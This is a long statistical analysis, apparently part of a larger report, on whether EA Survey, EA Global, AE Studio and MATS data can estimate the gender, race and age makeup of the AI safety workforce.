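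Multiplying the gender ratios is just as risky. There were 2.6 men for every woman in the 2024 sample. Men were 2.43 times as likely as women to prioritise AI risk in 2018 and 1.44 times as likely to choose research in 2024. The product is about 9.2 men for every woman, or 90% men. This calculation mixes two editions and assumes that the gender gap in research is as large among AI prioritisers as in the whole sample. But men may choose research more often because more of them prioritise AI risk.

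Suppose that the 2018 ratio still held in 2024, and that 35% of AI prioritisers and 9.6% of everyone else choose research, regardless of gender:

| Invented breakdown of the 2024 sample | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI prioritisers | 551 | 87 |
| AI prioritisers who choose research | 193 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 767 | 417 |
| Others who choose research | 74 | 40 |
| Share of the whole sample who choose research | 20% | 14% |

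These numbers reproduce the published gender gap in research, although men and women with the same opinion about AI risk are equally likely to pursue research. In this scenario, 223 people both prioritise AI risk and pursue research, almost twice as many as the multiplication gave, and 86% of them are men instead of 90%. Other breakdowns would fit the published figures equally well.

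## Who attends EA Global conferences

The EA Survey has no response rate, but CEA knows how many people applied to EA Global, how many it accepted and how many registered. It can therefore compare the people it accepted with all applicants, and those who registered with those it accepted.

The demographic figures come from application forms and post-conference feedback forms. CEA's fullest analysis, *Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022* (Labenz, Li and Eli_Nathan, 2023), covers that year's three conferences in London, San Francisco and Washington DC.

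### From application to feedback form

According to CEA's guide *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, the admissions team evaluates each application, and the people it accepts then register and choose a ticket. The default price is $500, with reduced and free tickets for people who need them. One acceptance covers all the EA Globals that year.

CEA aims the conferences at people who understand the core ideas of effective altruism and are taking significant action on them. It suspects that many suitable people never apply because they overestimate the admissions bar or doubt that attending would justify the cost. In 2026 Solar, who helps organise the events, still described the bar as "more accessible than people often assume".

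CEA accepted about 76% of nearly 6,000 applicants in 2022 and 84% of about 3,500 in 2024. The admissions team looks mainly at how well applicants understand effective altruism and whether attending would help them, or others, do more good. It tries to filter out people who mostly want to socialise. Like the survey, EA Global therefore misses most people with little involvement in the movement, but CEA excludes them deliberately. According to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*, CEA now welcomes people who could fill skills gaps but have not yet engaged deeply with the community, so an experienced security engineer who works on AI and has never been to an EA meeting would have a better chance of admission today than in 2022.

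Some people who are accepted to EA Global can't afford to attend. Until 2022 CEA could fund travel to any conference that had accepted the applicant, as *EA Global 2023 applications are now open* explains, but it cut most of these grants for 2023. In 2024, 216 people cancelled their tickets because they couldn't afford to attend. Another 360 did not attend the Bay Area or London conference after CEA refused them travel support, although some of them may have had other reasons. Travel costs matter most to people who live far from the venues, so the 2022 figures describe conferences that were unusually easy to attend from abroad.

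Most attendees don't fill in the feedback form. The three conferences in 2022 had about 1,300 to 1,500 people each, according to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*, and around 1,200 people in total, or roughly 30%, gave feedback. At the Bay Area conference in 2024, 184 of 820 attendees responded (22%), and at the London conference in 2025, 523 of 1,596 did (33%). Only 5% to 10% of attendees answer the follow-up survey that CEA sends three or four months after each event.

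The 2022 feedback suggests that people who skip questions may differ from those who answer them. Attendees rated how welcome they had felt from 1 to 5, and the overall average was 4.51, which was lower than both the average for people of colour and the average for everyone else who gave their race. The people who left the race question blank must therefore have given lower ratings on average. CEA also expects that people who felt unwelcome might not come back, in which case later feedback would miss them.

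### Applicants and attendees in 2022

| EA Global 2022 | Applicants | Registered attendees | Speakers and MCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or non-binary | 35% | 33% | 43% |
| People of colour | 38% | 33% | 28% |

Of the registered attendees, 67% were white, 24% Asian, 5% Hispanic, 2% Black and 1% multiracial. (The figures add up to 99% because of rounding.)

People of colour made up a smaller share of attendees than of applicants. The difference of five points looks modest, but it implies a noticeable gap in each group's chances. The ratio of people of colour to white people was 0.38/0.62 among applicants and 0.33/0.67 among attendees. Dividing the second by the first gives

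(0.33 / 0.67) / (0.38 / 0.62) ≈ 0.80

so applicants of colour were about 20% less likely than white applicants to end up as attendees. The same calculation gives 0.91 for women and non-binary applicants compared with men. Because CEA rounded its percentages, the true values could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.84 for race and from 0.87 to 0.96 for gender. Rounding alone cannot explain either gap.

CEA's best guess about race was that applicants of colour were newer to effective altruism, which would count against them because the admissions process rewards familiarity with its ideas. An earlier analysis by SEADS, a group of volunteer data analysts in Switzerland who studied CEA's feedback forms, somewhat supports this. At a virtual EA Global in 2020, white attendees were significantly more likely than others to have attended one of the conferences before. But past attendance is only a rough measure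 of how well someone knows the ideas. Evaluators do not see applicants' answers to the race question, but they do see names and countries of residence, so bias is still possible.

Some of the gap could also have arisen after admission. One reader of the analysis reported that two people at a conference had blamed the cut in travel grants. That is a plausible explanation for 2023 but a poor one for 2022, when the grants were still generous. Visa problems could have had a similar effect in either year.

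Repeat attendance is another possible explanation. In 2024, 2,294 people attended EA Global a total of 2,870 times, an average of 1.25 each. Labenz and colleagues do not specify whether they counted people or registrations. Suppose they counted registrations, the average was the same in 2022, and admission rates did not differ by race, so that people of colour made up 38% of those admitted, as they did of applicants. If white people attended an average of 1.35 conferences each and people of colour 1.09, people of colour would make up 33% of registrations. A difference that large in attendance seems unlikely, so repeat attendance probably doesn't fully explain the lower share. CEA could settle the question by publishing acceptance rates by race. It said in 2023 that it was investigating, but no results appear to be public.

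### How CEA classified race

In 2022 the application and feedback forms had a free-text box for race. Assistants then read each distinct answer and decided whether the person was a person of colour and which US census category fitted best. CEA counted white Hispanic attendees as people of colour.

The second decision was harder. Li, who did most of the analysis, gave the example of someone who writes "Thai / Indian". This person is almost certainly a person of colour, but might have ticked either "Asian" or "multiracial" on a form with boxes. Li therefore considered the finer breakdown less accurate than the division into two groups. The same problem may explain why only 1% of attendees appear as multiracial, a far smaller share than in the EA Survey, where people tick the boxes themselves.

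CEA often had no recorded answer from speakers about their ethnicity or gender. In those cases it relied on what its staff knew about the person, and it acknowledged that staff could have misjudged someone's ethnicity or missed speakers who are non-binary but have not said so publicly.

Several readers objected to the combined category "people of colour". One asked why CEA used it instead of reporting on the specific groups that are underrepresented in effective altruism. Asian attendees accounted for 24 of the category's 33 percentage points, so its total is little guide to Black or Hispanic attendance. Another reader pointed out that "Asian" is also too broad, because it covers three fifths of humanity. Among Asian Americans, 25% of those of Burmese origin live in poverty, compared with 6% of those of Indian origin. A third reader wanted to separate Chinese Americans from Chinese nationals.

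Li replied that a finer analysis would be unreliable, because of the hand coding and the small numbers in each group, and would take more work than CEA could justify at the time. The events team knew that the term hides important differences and did not plan around it alone. The small numbers are a convincing objection for speakers and feedback scores, but a weaker one for attendance, since 2% of some 4,000 registrations is about 80, enough to follow from year to year. The best remedy would be a form with fixed categories that allows more than one answer.

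### Speakers and regional conferences

Women and non-binary people made up 43% of speakers and MCs in 2022, a higher share than among attendees. That figure includes people who led meetups or introduced others on stage, and it counts someone who appeared in two sessions twice. Among speakers in talks, interviews and workshops, the share was 34.5%, only slightly higher than among attendees. The share of people of colour was about the same on either count (27.3% compared with 28%).

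CEA has tracked its speakers since 2018, although it checked the other years' figures less carefully than those for 2022:

| Speakers and MCs at EA Global | Women or non-binary | People of colour |
|---|---|---|
| London 2018 | 41.5% | 13% |
| San Francisco 2019 | 38% | 25% |
| London 2019 | 51% | 30% |
| San Francisco 2020 (held online) | 55% | 25% |
| London 2021 | 43% | 25% |
| All three conferences in 2022 | 43% | 28% |
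| San Francisco 2023 | 47% | 29% |

The speaker figures mainly reflect whom CEA invited. Its team first approaches people from underrepresented groups and speakers likely to be in demand. It tracks race and gender in a spreadsheet and adjusts later invitations according to who has accepted. CEA stressed that it does not invite anyone solely because of race or gender. One reader replied that nobody had accused it of that, and that race and gender presumably still decide some close cases under such a system. A conference can have many women speakers without having many women in the audience, so the speaker figures are not useful for estimating the make-up of the community.

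The figures for EA Global also leave out the regional EAGx conferences, where the audience can be very different. In 2022 about 80% of attendees at EAGxSingapore were people of colour, compared with 53% of speakers. At EAGxLatAm, about half of attendees were Latin American or Hispanic, a quarter were white and not Hispanic, and a quarter belonged to other groups. Most attendees at EAGxIndia were Asian.

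EAGx events are mainly for people from the surrounding region, so these results are not surprising, but they show how much the choice of venue affects the overall mix of attendees. CEA expected some of these attendees to come to EA Global later, since people often move from one series to the other, but it expected the cut in travel grants to slow this movement.

### Are attendees more diverse than survey respondents?

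Labenz and colleagues concluded that EA Global applicants and attendees were more diverse than EA Survey respondents. They compared the 2022 conferences with the 2020 survey. The 2022 survey is a better match because it ran late in the same year.

| | EA Global 2022 attendees | EA Survey 2020, as CEA reported it | EA Survey 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, non-binary or self-described | 33% | 29% | 34% |
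| People of colour, or not only white | 33% | 22% | 22% |

In the 2022 survey, 66.2% of respondents were men. The 33.8% who were not is a slightly larger share than at the conferences, so the gender gap between attendees and survey respondents disappears. CEA had already described the two groups as having about the same gender composition.

In feedback forms from EA Global London in 2019, SEADS counted 242 men, 98 women and 5 others, so 29.9% were not men, compared with 29.8% in that year's survey. The forms from the two virtual conferences of 2020 match the survey less well. At the first, 52 of the 122 people who gave their gender were not men (43%), and at the second, an EAGx event, 114 of 350 were not (33%), compared with 29.5% in the 2020 survey. The first conference took place online at very short notice and produced few responses, but the difference is too large to be due to chance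 in a random sample of that size. Online events may attract a different audience because they have no travel or hotel costs, or women may have been more willing than men to fill in the form.

The two sources agree closely on the gender mix at in-person conferences. This is modest evidence that neither has a large gender bias of its own, though many of the same people probably appear in both.

The racial gap is real. It is 11 points in the 2022 comparison, and it does not depend much on the choice of survey year. (CEA's figure of 22% for 2020 matches neither of the two ways of counting in Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Demographics*.)

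Different definitions may account for part of the 11-point gap. A Spaniard or an Argentinian who ticks only "white" counts as white in the survey, but someone coding the same person's free-text answer might have recorded it as Hispanic. Counting all the Hispanic and multiracial attendees as white would still leave 26% who were Asian or Black. In the survey, 22% were other than white, including Hispanic and mixed respondents. Definitions can therefore explain at most about seven of the 11 points, and probably fewer, because anyone who ticks both "white" and "Hispanic" in the survey already counts as other than white.

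CEA's admissions process cannot explain the difference, since applicants were even less likely to be white than attendees. It must come from who applies to a conference or who answers a survey.

After the 2020 survey, a CEA staff member suggested that conferences appeal more to newcomers, who are more diverse, while long-standing members are more likely to answer the survey. The survey team doubted that conferences appeal more to newcomers, because attendees did not seem to be clearly newer than survey respondents. At EA Global: Reconnect in 2021, for example, only 46% of those who answered CEA's questions had first engaged seriously with effective altruism in 2018 or later. The survey team thought age was a better explanation, because CEA's audiences included more young people and students, and students in the survey were slightly less likely than other respondents to be white. But this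 slight difference could account for only a small part of an 11-point gap.

The remaining possibility is that non-white members are less likely than white members to answer the survey, in which case it overstates how white the community is. But the conference figures might equally overstate the non-white share, since two of the three conferences in 2022 were in the United States, where, as in Britain, many people at the universities and technology companies from which effective altruism recruits are Asian. Determining which source is more accurate would require figures by country for both.

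### Age

CEA's 2022 analysis did not cover age, so the best figures are older. SEADS found an average age of 27.4 at EA Global London in 2019, compared with 30.7 in that year's EA Survey. With about 345 responses and a standard deviation of about six years, random variation would move the London average by only about 0.6 years either way. At the two virtual conferences of 2020, the averages were 27.5 and 29.1, while the average in that year's survey was 29.7.

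Figures that CEA released in 2021 for a wider range of events also show that most attendees were young. Between 83% and 96% were aged 18 to 35, depending on the event. At least one of the events was for students, which may explain the highest figure. In the 2020 survey, about 80% of respondents were under 35.

Conference audiences were therefore even younger than the survey sample, though perhaps not by as much as the London figures suggest. People with children or demanding jobs may find it easier to spend ten minutes on a form than a weekend at a conference. It is unknown whether audiences are still younger than survey respondents. The average age of respondents has risen since then, and CEA now gives more weight to professional experience in admissions, which should make its audiences older too.

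### What CEA has published since 2022

CEA does not appear to have published the gender, race or age of EA Global attendees for any year from 2023 to 2026. The only demographic analysis listed in *Effective Altruism Global*, the EA Forum's index of posts about the conferences, which runs to August 2025, is the one for 2022. The 2023 figures cover speakers in San Francisco but not attendees.

CEA has continued to release other numbers about EA Global, but the reports cited here don't describe who attended. *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025) reports record attendance, the cost per person and how likely attendees were to recommend the event. In 2026, CEA announced that the number of different people attending EA Global had grown by 28% in a year, to 2,943. Solar expected that year's London conference to be the largest yet.

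The missing years matter because the selection of attendees has changed so much. The cut in travel grants probably reduced attendance from poorer and more distant countries. Acceptance rates rose by eight percentage points between 2022 and 2024, which may have helped applicants new to the movement, and the more lenient treatment of experienced professionals may have brought in people with few ties to it. In 2025 the series went to New York for the first time. Travel support has also become better targeted, with attendees using about 98% of the support that CEA approved for London in 2025, compared with 70% to 75% in the past. These changes could have raised or lowered the share of non-white attendees, and anyone who uses the 2022 figures for a 2026 conference is assuming that the effects cancelled out.

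### How many attendees work on AI safety?

CEA has not published a breakdown of attendees by the cause they work on. The only count by field comes from *A quick poll of 105 people at EAG on Friday evening*, whose author walked around a room at a London conference in April 2022 and asked people which field they were in or, "more importantly", wanted to be in. Thirty-two of the 105 people (30%) named AI alignment or AI governance. Community building came next with 15, and 11 did not know yet.

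With a sample of that size, random error alone gives a range of about 22% to 39%. The poll covered perhaps a third of the people in one room during one hour, and its author said it was just for fun. The wording is a bigger problem, because the 32 include people who hoped to work on AI safety but did not yet do so. On the other hand, some of the seven who answered "law or policy" may have worked on AI policy. The result is enough to show that AI was a common interest at the conference, but not to estimate how many attendees had jobs in the field.

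A reader of the poll suggested counting the profiles in the conference app. Timmerman did something similar for EAGx Amsterdam in 2025 in *Mapping the EA Community*, using automated text analysis to find which causes 650 attendees mentioned. This method has the same weakness as the poll. People describe both their experience and their interests, so a student who wants to learn about AI safety can add to the total as a researcher does.

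The EA Global closest to an AI safety conference was the one held in the Bay Area in February 2024, which focused on global catastrophic risks. *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 Global Catastrophic Risks* (2024) includes no count of attendees by field. Some respondents to the feedback survey complained that there was too much about AI and too little about other risks. About 90% of respondents thought it more likely than not that they would have come to an ordinary EA Global instead. This suggests that the theme attracted few people who would not otherwise have come, but it doesn't show how many stayed away because of the theme. CEA dropped the special focus for 2025, partly because of this result.

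CEA has also not published the gender or race of attendees by cause, and the overall figures are compatible with almost any breakdown. In 2022, 33% of attendees were women or non-binary. The share could have been 33% both among attendees who were in AI safety or wanted to be and among everyone else. It would also be 33% overall if the AI safety group made up 30% of attendees and the share was 20% in that group and about 39% among everyone else. CEA asks applicants about their gender, work and plans, so it could probably find out which is closer to the truth.

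## Comparison with people known to work on AI safety

The most direct comparison between effective altruists and AI safety researchers comes from two surveys in spring 2024. AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), gave largely the same questions to alignment researchers and to effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work.

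The company posted the forms on the EA Forum and LessWrong and promised a $40 donation for every respondent who qualified. To qualify, alignment researchers needed current grant funding, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. About 250 effective altruists responded, and *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports about 125 responses from alignment researchers.

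| AE Studio, 2024 | Effective altruists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 84% |
| Men for every woman | about 2 | almost 9 |
| Age of the majority | over 30 | under 30 |
| Politically progressive | about 80% | about 55% |
| Involved for at least two years | about 65% | about 40% |

If there are m men for every woman, women make up 1/(m + 1) of the men and women combined, which is 33% for the effective altruists and 10% for the alignment researchers. All percentages of women below also leave out other genders. The 2024 EA Survey had 1,318 men and 504 women, so the comparable figure for the community is 28%. AE Studio's EA sample had only about 225 men and women, so the difference between 33% and 28% could be due to chance.

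Chance is unlikely to explain the low share of women among the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed. The sample included only about a dozen women, but the 95% confidence interval for their share is roughly 6% to 17%, well below the 28% in the effective altruism community. The researchers were also younger than community members, whose median age was 31 in 2024. AE Studio's main results do not cover race or nationality.

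### Doubts about the alignment sample

One LessWrong reader gave up on the alignment survey partway through because it was too long. He expected busy, established researchers to do the same, especially as few of them knew AE Studio, and thought the sample would be mostly junior people without full-time jobs in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. Respondents came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped to lead one.

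Another reader had heard of the survey in AI Safety Camp's Slack workspace. The camp, a training programme, was short of money at the time. He wanted it to get the $40 donation and wasn't sure he counted as an alignment researcher. Of the 93 alignment respondents who directed a donation, 37 chose the camp, although only seven people in the sample said they were involved in it. The mix of respondents affected some results, since about 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not.

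It seems to have mattered less for gender. When MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, asked whether experienced respondents were more likely to be men, AE Studio divided its sample at several levels of experience. The ratio of men to women was about 5 to 1 with a cutoff of six months, about 8 to 1 with a cutoff of one year, and about 9 to 1 with higher cutoffs. AE Studio's wording doesn't make clear whether these ratios describe respondents above or below each cutoff, but the lower ratios presumably belong to the newcomers. If so, a sample with more established researchers would have had an even smaller share of women.

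### The dispute over engaged effective altruists

The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey considered AI risk and other existential risks less promising than global health and animal welfare. This surprised both the company and the respondents, who had predicted that the community would rate these risks at 4.43 out of 5 on average, but whose own ratings averaged 3.84.

David Moss of Rethink Priorities objected that in the EA Survey's much larger samples, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk across all respondents, and animal welfare was well behind both. The overall average also did not show that highly engaged people supported longtermist causes more strongly, as Rethink Priorities had found in 2020.

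AE Studio answered that the two samples were not comparable because its own respondents were actively involved in a cause, whereas the EA Survey was open to people only loosely connected to the movement. Moss replied that the EA Survey still included more actively involved people than AE Studio's survey did. More than 500 EA Survey respondents worked at EA organisations and about 800 did direct work on a cause, and both groups rated AI risk and biosecurity highest.

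AE Studio also asked how promising each cause was, while the EA Survey asks how much of the movement's resources each should get. AE Studio thought its wording might make causes compete less, since a respondent can call all of them very promising. Moss considered this a weakness in a measure of priorities, and added that people may use "promising" for something at an early stage. But he admitted that this usage could hardly explain the high ratings for global health, one of the movement's oldest causes.

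AE Studio also argued that its data were newer than the 2020 and 2022 results Moss had cited, and that more of its respondents disagreed than agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus (about 45% compared with 25%). Moss thought people might reject the idea of a main focus and still want these causes to get the most money. Later that year, the 2024 EA Survey weakened the argument about newer data, since more respondents gave the top rating to AI risk than to any other cause.

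Moss's argument is stronger, and AE Studio itself said it would rely more on the EA Survey's ratings to guide decisions, because that survey had a larger sample and more precise questions. Two details also suggest that AE Studio's EA sample was unusual. Only 164 of the roughly 250 respondents directed a donation, so up to a third may not have met the five-hour requirement. About half of those 164 chose an organisation that works on animal welfare, while 17 chose the Long-Term Future Fund.

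The more serious problem is that AE Studio intended its EA survey for people outside technical alignment. A reader pointed out that this would lower the support for AI safety that the survey measured. Suppose a community has 1,000 engaged members. If 200 are alignment researchers who all rank AI safety first, and 35% of the other 800 also rank it first, then it is the top cause for 48% of the community but only 35% of the people the survey was meant for.

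The same exclusion skews the gender comparison. Alignment researchers are mostly men, so leaving them out raises the share of women among the remaining members. AE Studio's two samples therefore exaggerate the gender difference between the community and its members who work on alignment. The EA Survey's figure of 28% women is a better baseline than AE Studio's 33%.

### Newer figures from MATS

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, pairs new researchers with established mentors. In response to AE Studio's results, it gave some ratios of its own:

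| Group | Men for every woman | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 8% |
| Scholars, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20% |
| Applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
| Applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |

MATS took the last figure as a sign of a large and recent change in who was entering the field, but the figure may be imprecise. MATS later published a breakdown of 719 applicants from summer 2024 and the following winter who gave their gender, and about 500 of them appear to have come from the winter cohort. If the summer ratio is based on only about 200 people, random error alone is about six percentage points either way.

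MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026) has newer figures. Its cohort numbers match the dates below if MATS ran two cohorts a year up to summer 2026.

| Cohort | Women among applicants | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (winter 2024–25) | 25% of 503 | 14 of 45 (31%) |
| 8.0 (summer 2025) | 28% of 825 | 12 of 54 (22%) |
| 9.0 (winter 2025–26) | 30% of 689 | 21 of 66 (32%) |
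| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 32% of 1,348 | 30 of 106 (28%) |

The share of women among applicants rose by nearly seven percentage points over the four cohorts, about three times the standard error. Across all four cohorts, women made up 28% of those who passed, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Men and women passed at similar rates (8.2% and 7.8%), so the selection process had little effect on the gender balance.

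These figures are much closer to the community's 28% than to the 10% in AE Studio's alignment sample, which is now out of date as a description of people entering the field. But only 54% to 62% of completed applications in each cohort included a gender. "Passed" means an applicant met the mentors' standard, though MATS had to use a substitute measure for the first two cohorts. MATS counted 56 people who passed for summer 2025, including two non-binary applicants, but its *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows in that cohort.

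In 2026, applicants to the fellowship could choose policy and strategy or technical governance as well as empirical and theoretical technical research. Among the 719 earlier applicants, women's interest exceeded men's most in AI governance, and men's exceeded women's most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. If more people now apply for governance work, the share of women could rise without any change among technical applicants.

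MATS considered its race data too incomplete to draw many conclusions from. The share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% in cohort 6.0 to 28% in 9.0, then fell to 8% in 10.0, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). The percentages for cohort 10.0 add up to only 75%, so missing answers or a change in coding probably caused much of that fall. In the 2019 EA Survey, 16% of respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one. MATS applicants were apparently more likely than EA community members to have studied at that level, at least until 2026.

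### Does seniority explain the spread?

In winter 2023–24, 20% of MATS scholars but 8% of mentors were women. This may be because mentors entered the field years earlier, when fewer women were joining. If so, the overall share of women would increase as the newer researchers gained experience, even without a special effort to promote them.

The field has grown fast enough for this to happen quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and 600 in 2025. Suppose that women made up 10% of the first 300, all of whom stayed, and 28% of the next 300, as they did of the applicants who passed at MATS. Women would then make up

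(30 + 84) / 600 = 19%

of technical researchers in 2025. This assumes that new researchers in general resemble those at MATS, which admits only a small fraction of its applicants.

Seniority is unlikely to be the whole explanation. AE Studio found about the same gender ratio among people with one year of experience as among those with several, although a dozen women are too few for a reliable comparison. Mentors may also be disproportionately men because MATS looks for well-known researchers in particular specialities. MATS had 57 mentors in summer 2025. At a ratio of 12 to 1, only about four of them would be women, so a few appointments could change the ratio considerably. Women may also leave the field sooner than men, and ruling that out would require following the same people over several years. MATS does not appear to have published a newer gender ratio for mentors.

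The type of work probably matters as much as seniority. The same field estimate includes 500 people in non-technical work in 2025, up from 100 in 2022, but AE Studio left such people out of its alignment survey. Nobody has measured the share of women in non-technical jobs. If it were 40%, and women made up 19% of technical staff, they would be about 29% of the whole workforce, almost the same as in the EA community. If it were 20%, the overall share would be about 19%.

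### The coverage problem

Even perfect data on the EA community would describe only part of the AI safety workforce. If a share e of the workforce belongs to the community, the overall share of women, W, is

W = e × a + (1 − e) × b

where a is the share of women among safety workers who belong to the community, and b is their share among everyone else in the field. The EA Survey could provide a, if it asked respondents whether they worked on AI safety. It can never provide b.

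Suppose that a is 20%. If b is completely unknown, W can be anywhere between e × a and e × a + (1 − e):

| Share of the workforce in EA (e) | W if b is unknown | W if b is between 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% to 36% | 18% to 24% |
| 50% | 10% to 60% | 15% to 30% |
| 20% | 4% to 84% | 12% to 36% |

The width of the first range is always 1 − e. A larger or more representative EA Survey would give a more precise estimate of a but would not narrow that range. Only information about b or evidence that e is high would narrow it.

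The nearest substitute for the share of women among safety workers outside EA is the share of women in AI jobs generally. According to LinkedIn figures that WomenTech Network reproduces, 26% of people newly hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025 were women. If the same percentage applied to safety workers outside EA, and half the safety workforce belonged to EA and was 15% women, then women would make up 20.5% of the whole safety workforce. But those hires include engineers and product staff with no connection to safety, and the figure covers only one country.

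It is also a mistake to use the community's 28% share of women for a, because the people who go into AI safety are not a random selection of effective altruists. An estimated 85% of AI prioritisers were men in 2018. AE Studio's alignment survey found that 10% of technical alignment researchers were women, with an upper limit of about 17%. If effective altruists had made up 80% of the field and 28% of them had been women, women would have been at least 22% of the field. Either effective altruists made up less than about 60% of technical alignment researchers in 2024, or the share of women among those effective altruists was much lower than in the community, and both could easily be true.

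### How many safety workers belong to EA?

There does not seem to be a published survey that asks a broad sample of AI safety workers whether they identify with effective altruism. The available evidence mostly concerns people whom EA organisations already knew.

About 200 people in or near longtermist work responded to a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) used the same engagement scale as that year's EA Survey and found that Open Philanthropy's respondents were much more engaged in EA than the EA Survey's. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy had mostly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. A machine learning professor who worked on safety without contact with these circles would probably not have received an invitation.

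The grantmaker repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya reports that university groups came first, with 25% naming them among the four most important influences on their careers, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and EA Global or EAGx conferences with 12%. Some people may have named more than one, so between 25% and 57% named at least one of the three.

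That range is not an estimate of e. Some university groups focus on AI safety, and people can owe their careers to 80,000 Hours without considering themselves effective altruists. Others may have joined the community through a friend or a book and named none of the three. The sample also includes people who work on other catastrophic risks, and Asya's team funds many of the organisations in question. Asya also gives the career stories of eight people whose work she considers important. Four of the stories mention effective altruism by name. The others mention the book *Superintelligence*, AI safety reading groups or research programmes, although some of these have close links to the movement.

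A February 2026 survey shows how difficult it is to sample the whole field. The 59 respondents to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* were guests at a summit run by CEA. One reader thought the guests came mainly from a cluster of people around EA and a few research centres, and that this cluster represented "maybe ~30%" of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. That figure is an impression of the share of ideas, not of workers. Another reader named several groups outside the cluster, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development and people at Anthropic. The organiser accepted that selection had favoured people with similar views, which was natural for an event about existential risk.

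The EA Survey allows a very rough estimate of e. In 2024, 28.7% of respondents, or at most about 600 people, worked full time on a cause they considered impactful. If a quarter of these respondents worked on AI safety and the survey reached 40% of all effective altruists doing such work, there would be about 370 effective altruists in AI safety, a third of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate of the field. If half of these respondents worked on AI safety, the share would be two thirds. If half did and the survey reached only 25%, the total would be about 1,190, more than the estimate for the whole field. Both the fraction working on AI safety and the survey's reach are guesses, and asking respondents which cause they work on would remove the need to guess the first.

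### Has recent hiring lowered the share?

The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the total workforce grew from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If the original 400 all stayed, newcomers made up almost two thirds of the field by 2025, so effective altruists' share of the field now depends mostly on the newcomers. For example, if effective altruists were 70% of the workforce in 2022 but only 40% of the newcomers, their share would have fallen to 51% by 2025, even though their number would have doubled from 280 to 560.

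In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, leaders of the movement strongly agreed that AI safety should include many people who are not into EA, and that top universities should have separate groups for the two. *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* had earlier proposed that AI safety grow within the machine learning community and that EA grow through other causes.

AI companies can also recruit safety researchers without going through the movement. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited external researchers, engineers and practitioners to apply for a safety fellowship running from September 2026 to February 2027. The fellowship's priorities include privacy, ethics and severe misuse, which attract people from well outside EA. According to Mentat, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI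 and only two or three at xAI. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) dates Olson's analysis to 18 March 2026. Her total would be a third of the 2025 workforce estimate, but the two counts may define safety work differently, and neither records people's ties to EA.

Governments and universities probably draw on an even wider pool. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, which rules out many people in the international effective altruism community. Universities can hire researchers who have worked on AI reliability for years without meeting any effective altruists. There are no public figures for the share of effective altruists among recent hires at either.

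Some evidence points the other way. Asya's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS, CEA, 80,000 Hours, university groups and the training organisation BlueDot Impact. So many newcomers still enter through programmes with EA-linked funding, and some of them will join the community. If e means the share who identify with effective altruism, it has probably fallen, but if it means the share whose careers the movement helped to start, it may have changed much less. The values of a and b would also differ between these definitions.

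### Whether trends carry over

The community could have too many or too few women compared with the workforce and still change in the same direction. That would happen if the same cause affected both, such as more women studying computer science. If e stays constant, the change in the workforce is

ΔW = e × Δa + (1 − e) × Δb

If EA members make up half of the AI safety workforce (e = 50%) and the share among them falls by three percentage points, the overall share falls by 1.5 points, unless the share among other workers also changes.

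The overall share of women in AI safety can change even if it stays the same both within EA and outside it, because the proportion of safety workers who are in EA can change. Suppose that women make up 15% of safety workers in EA and 25% of the rest. If the proportion in EA falls from 70% to 40%, the overall share of women rises from 18% to 21%. A community survey would show no trend, because the share of women among safety workers in EA is still 15%.

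The available gender trends go in opposite directions, so the EA community's trend would have been a misleading guide to the trend among new MATS applicants. In the EA Survey, women fell from 31% of men and women in 2022 to 28% in 2024. Among MATS applicants, they rose from 18% in winter 2023–24 to 25% a year later and 32% in summer 2026. The periods overlap only partly. A change in recruitment channels could explain the fall in the EA Survey, and the growth of governance work may explain part of the rise at MATS.

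Age trends in the EA community are also unlikely to hold for the AI safety workforce, because the workforce has grown much faster. The average age of EA Survey respondents rose by almost two years between 2022 and 2024. If the 400 safety workers of 2022 had an average age of 28 and all stayed, they would have averaged 31 three years later, but adding 700 newcomers with an average age of 27 would have brought the average for the whole workforce down to 28.5.
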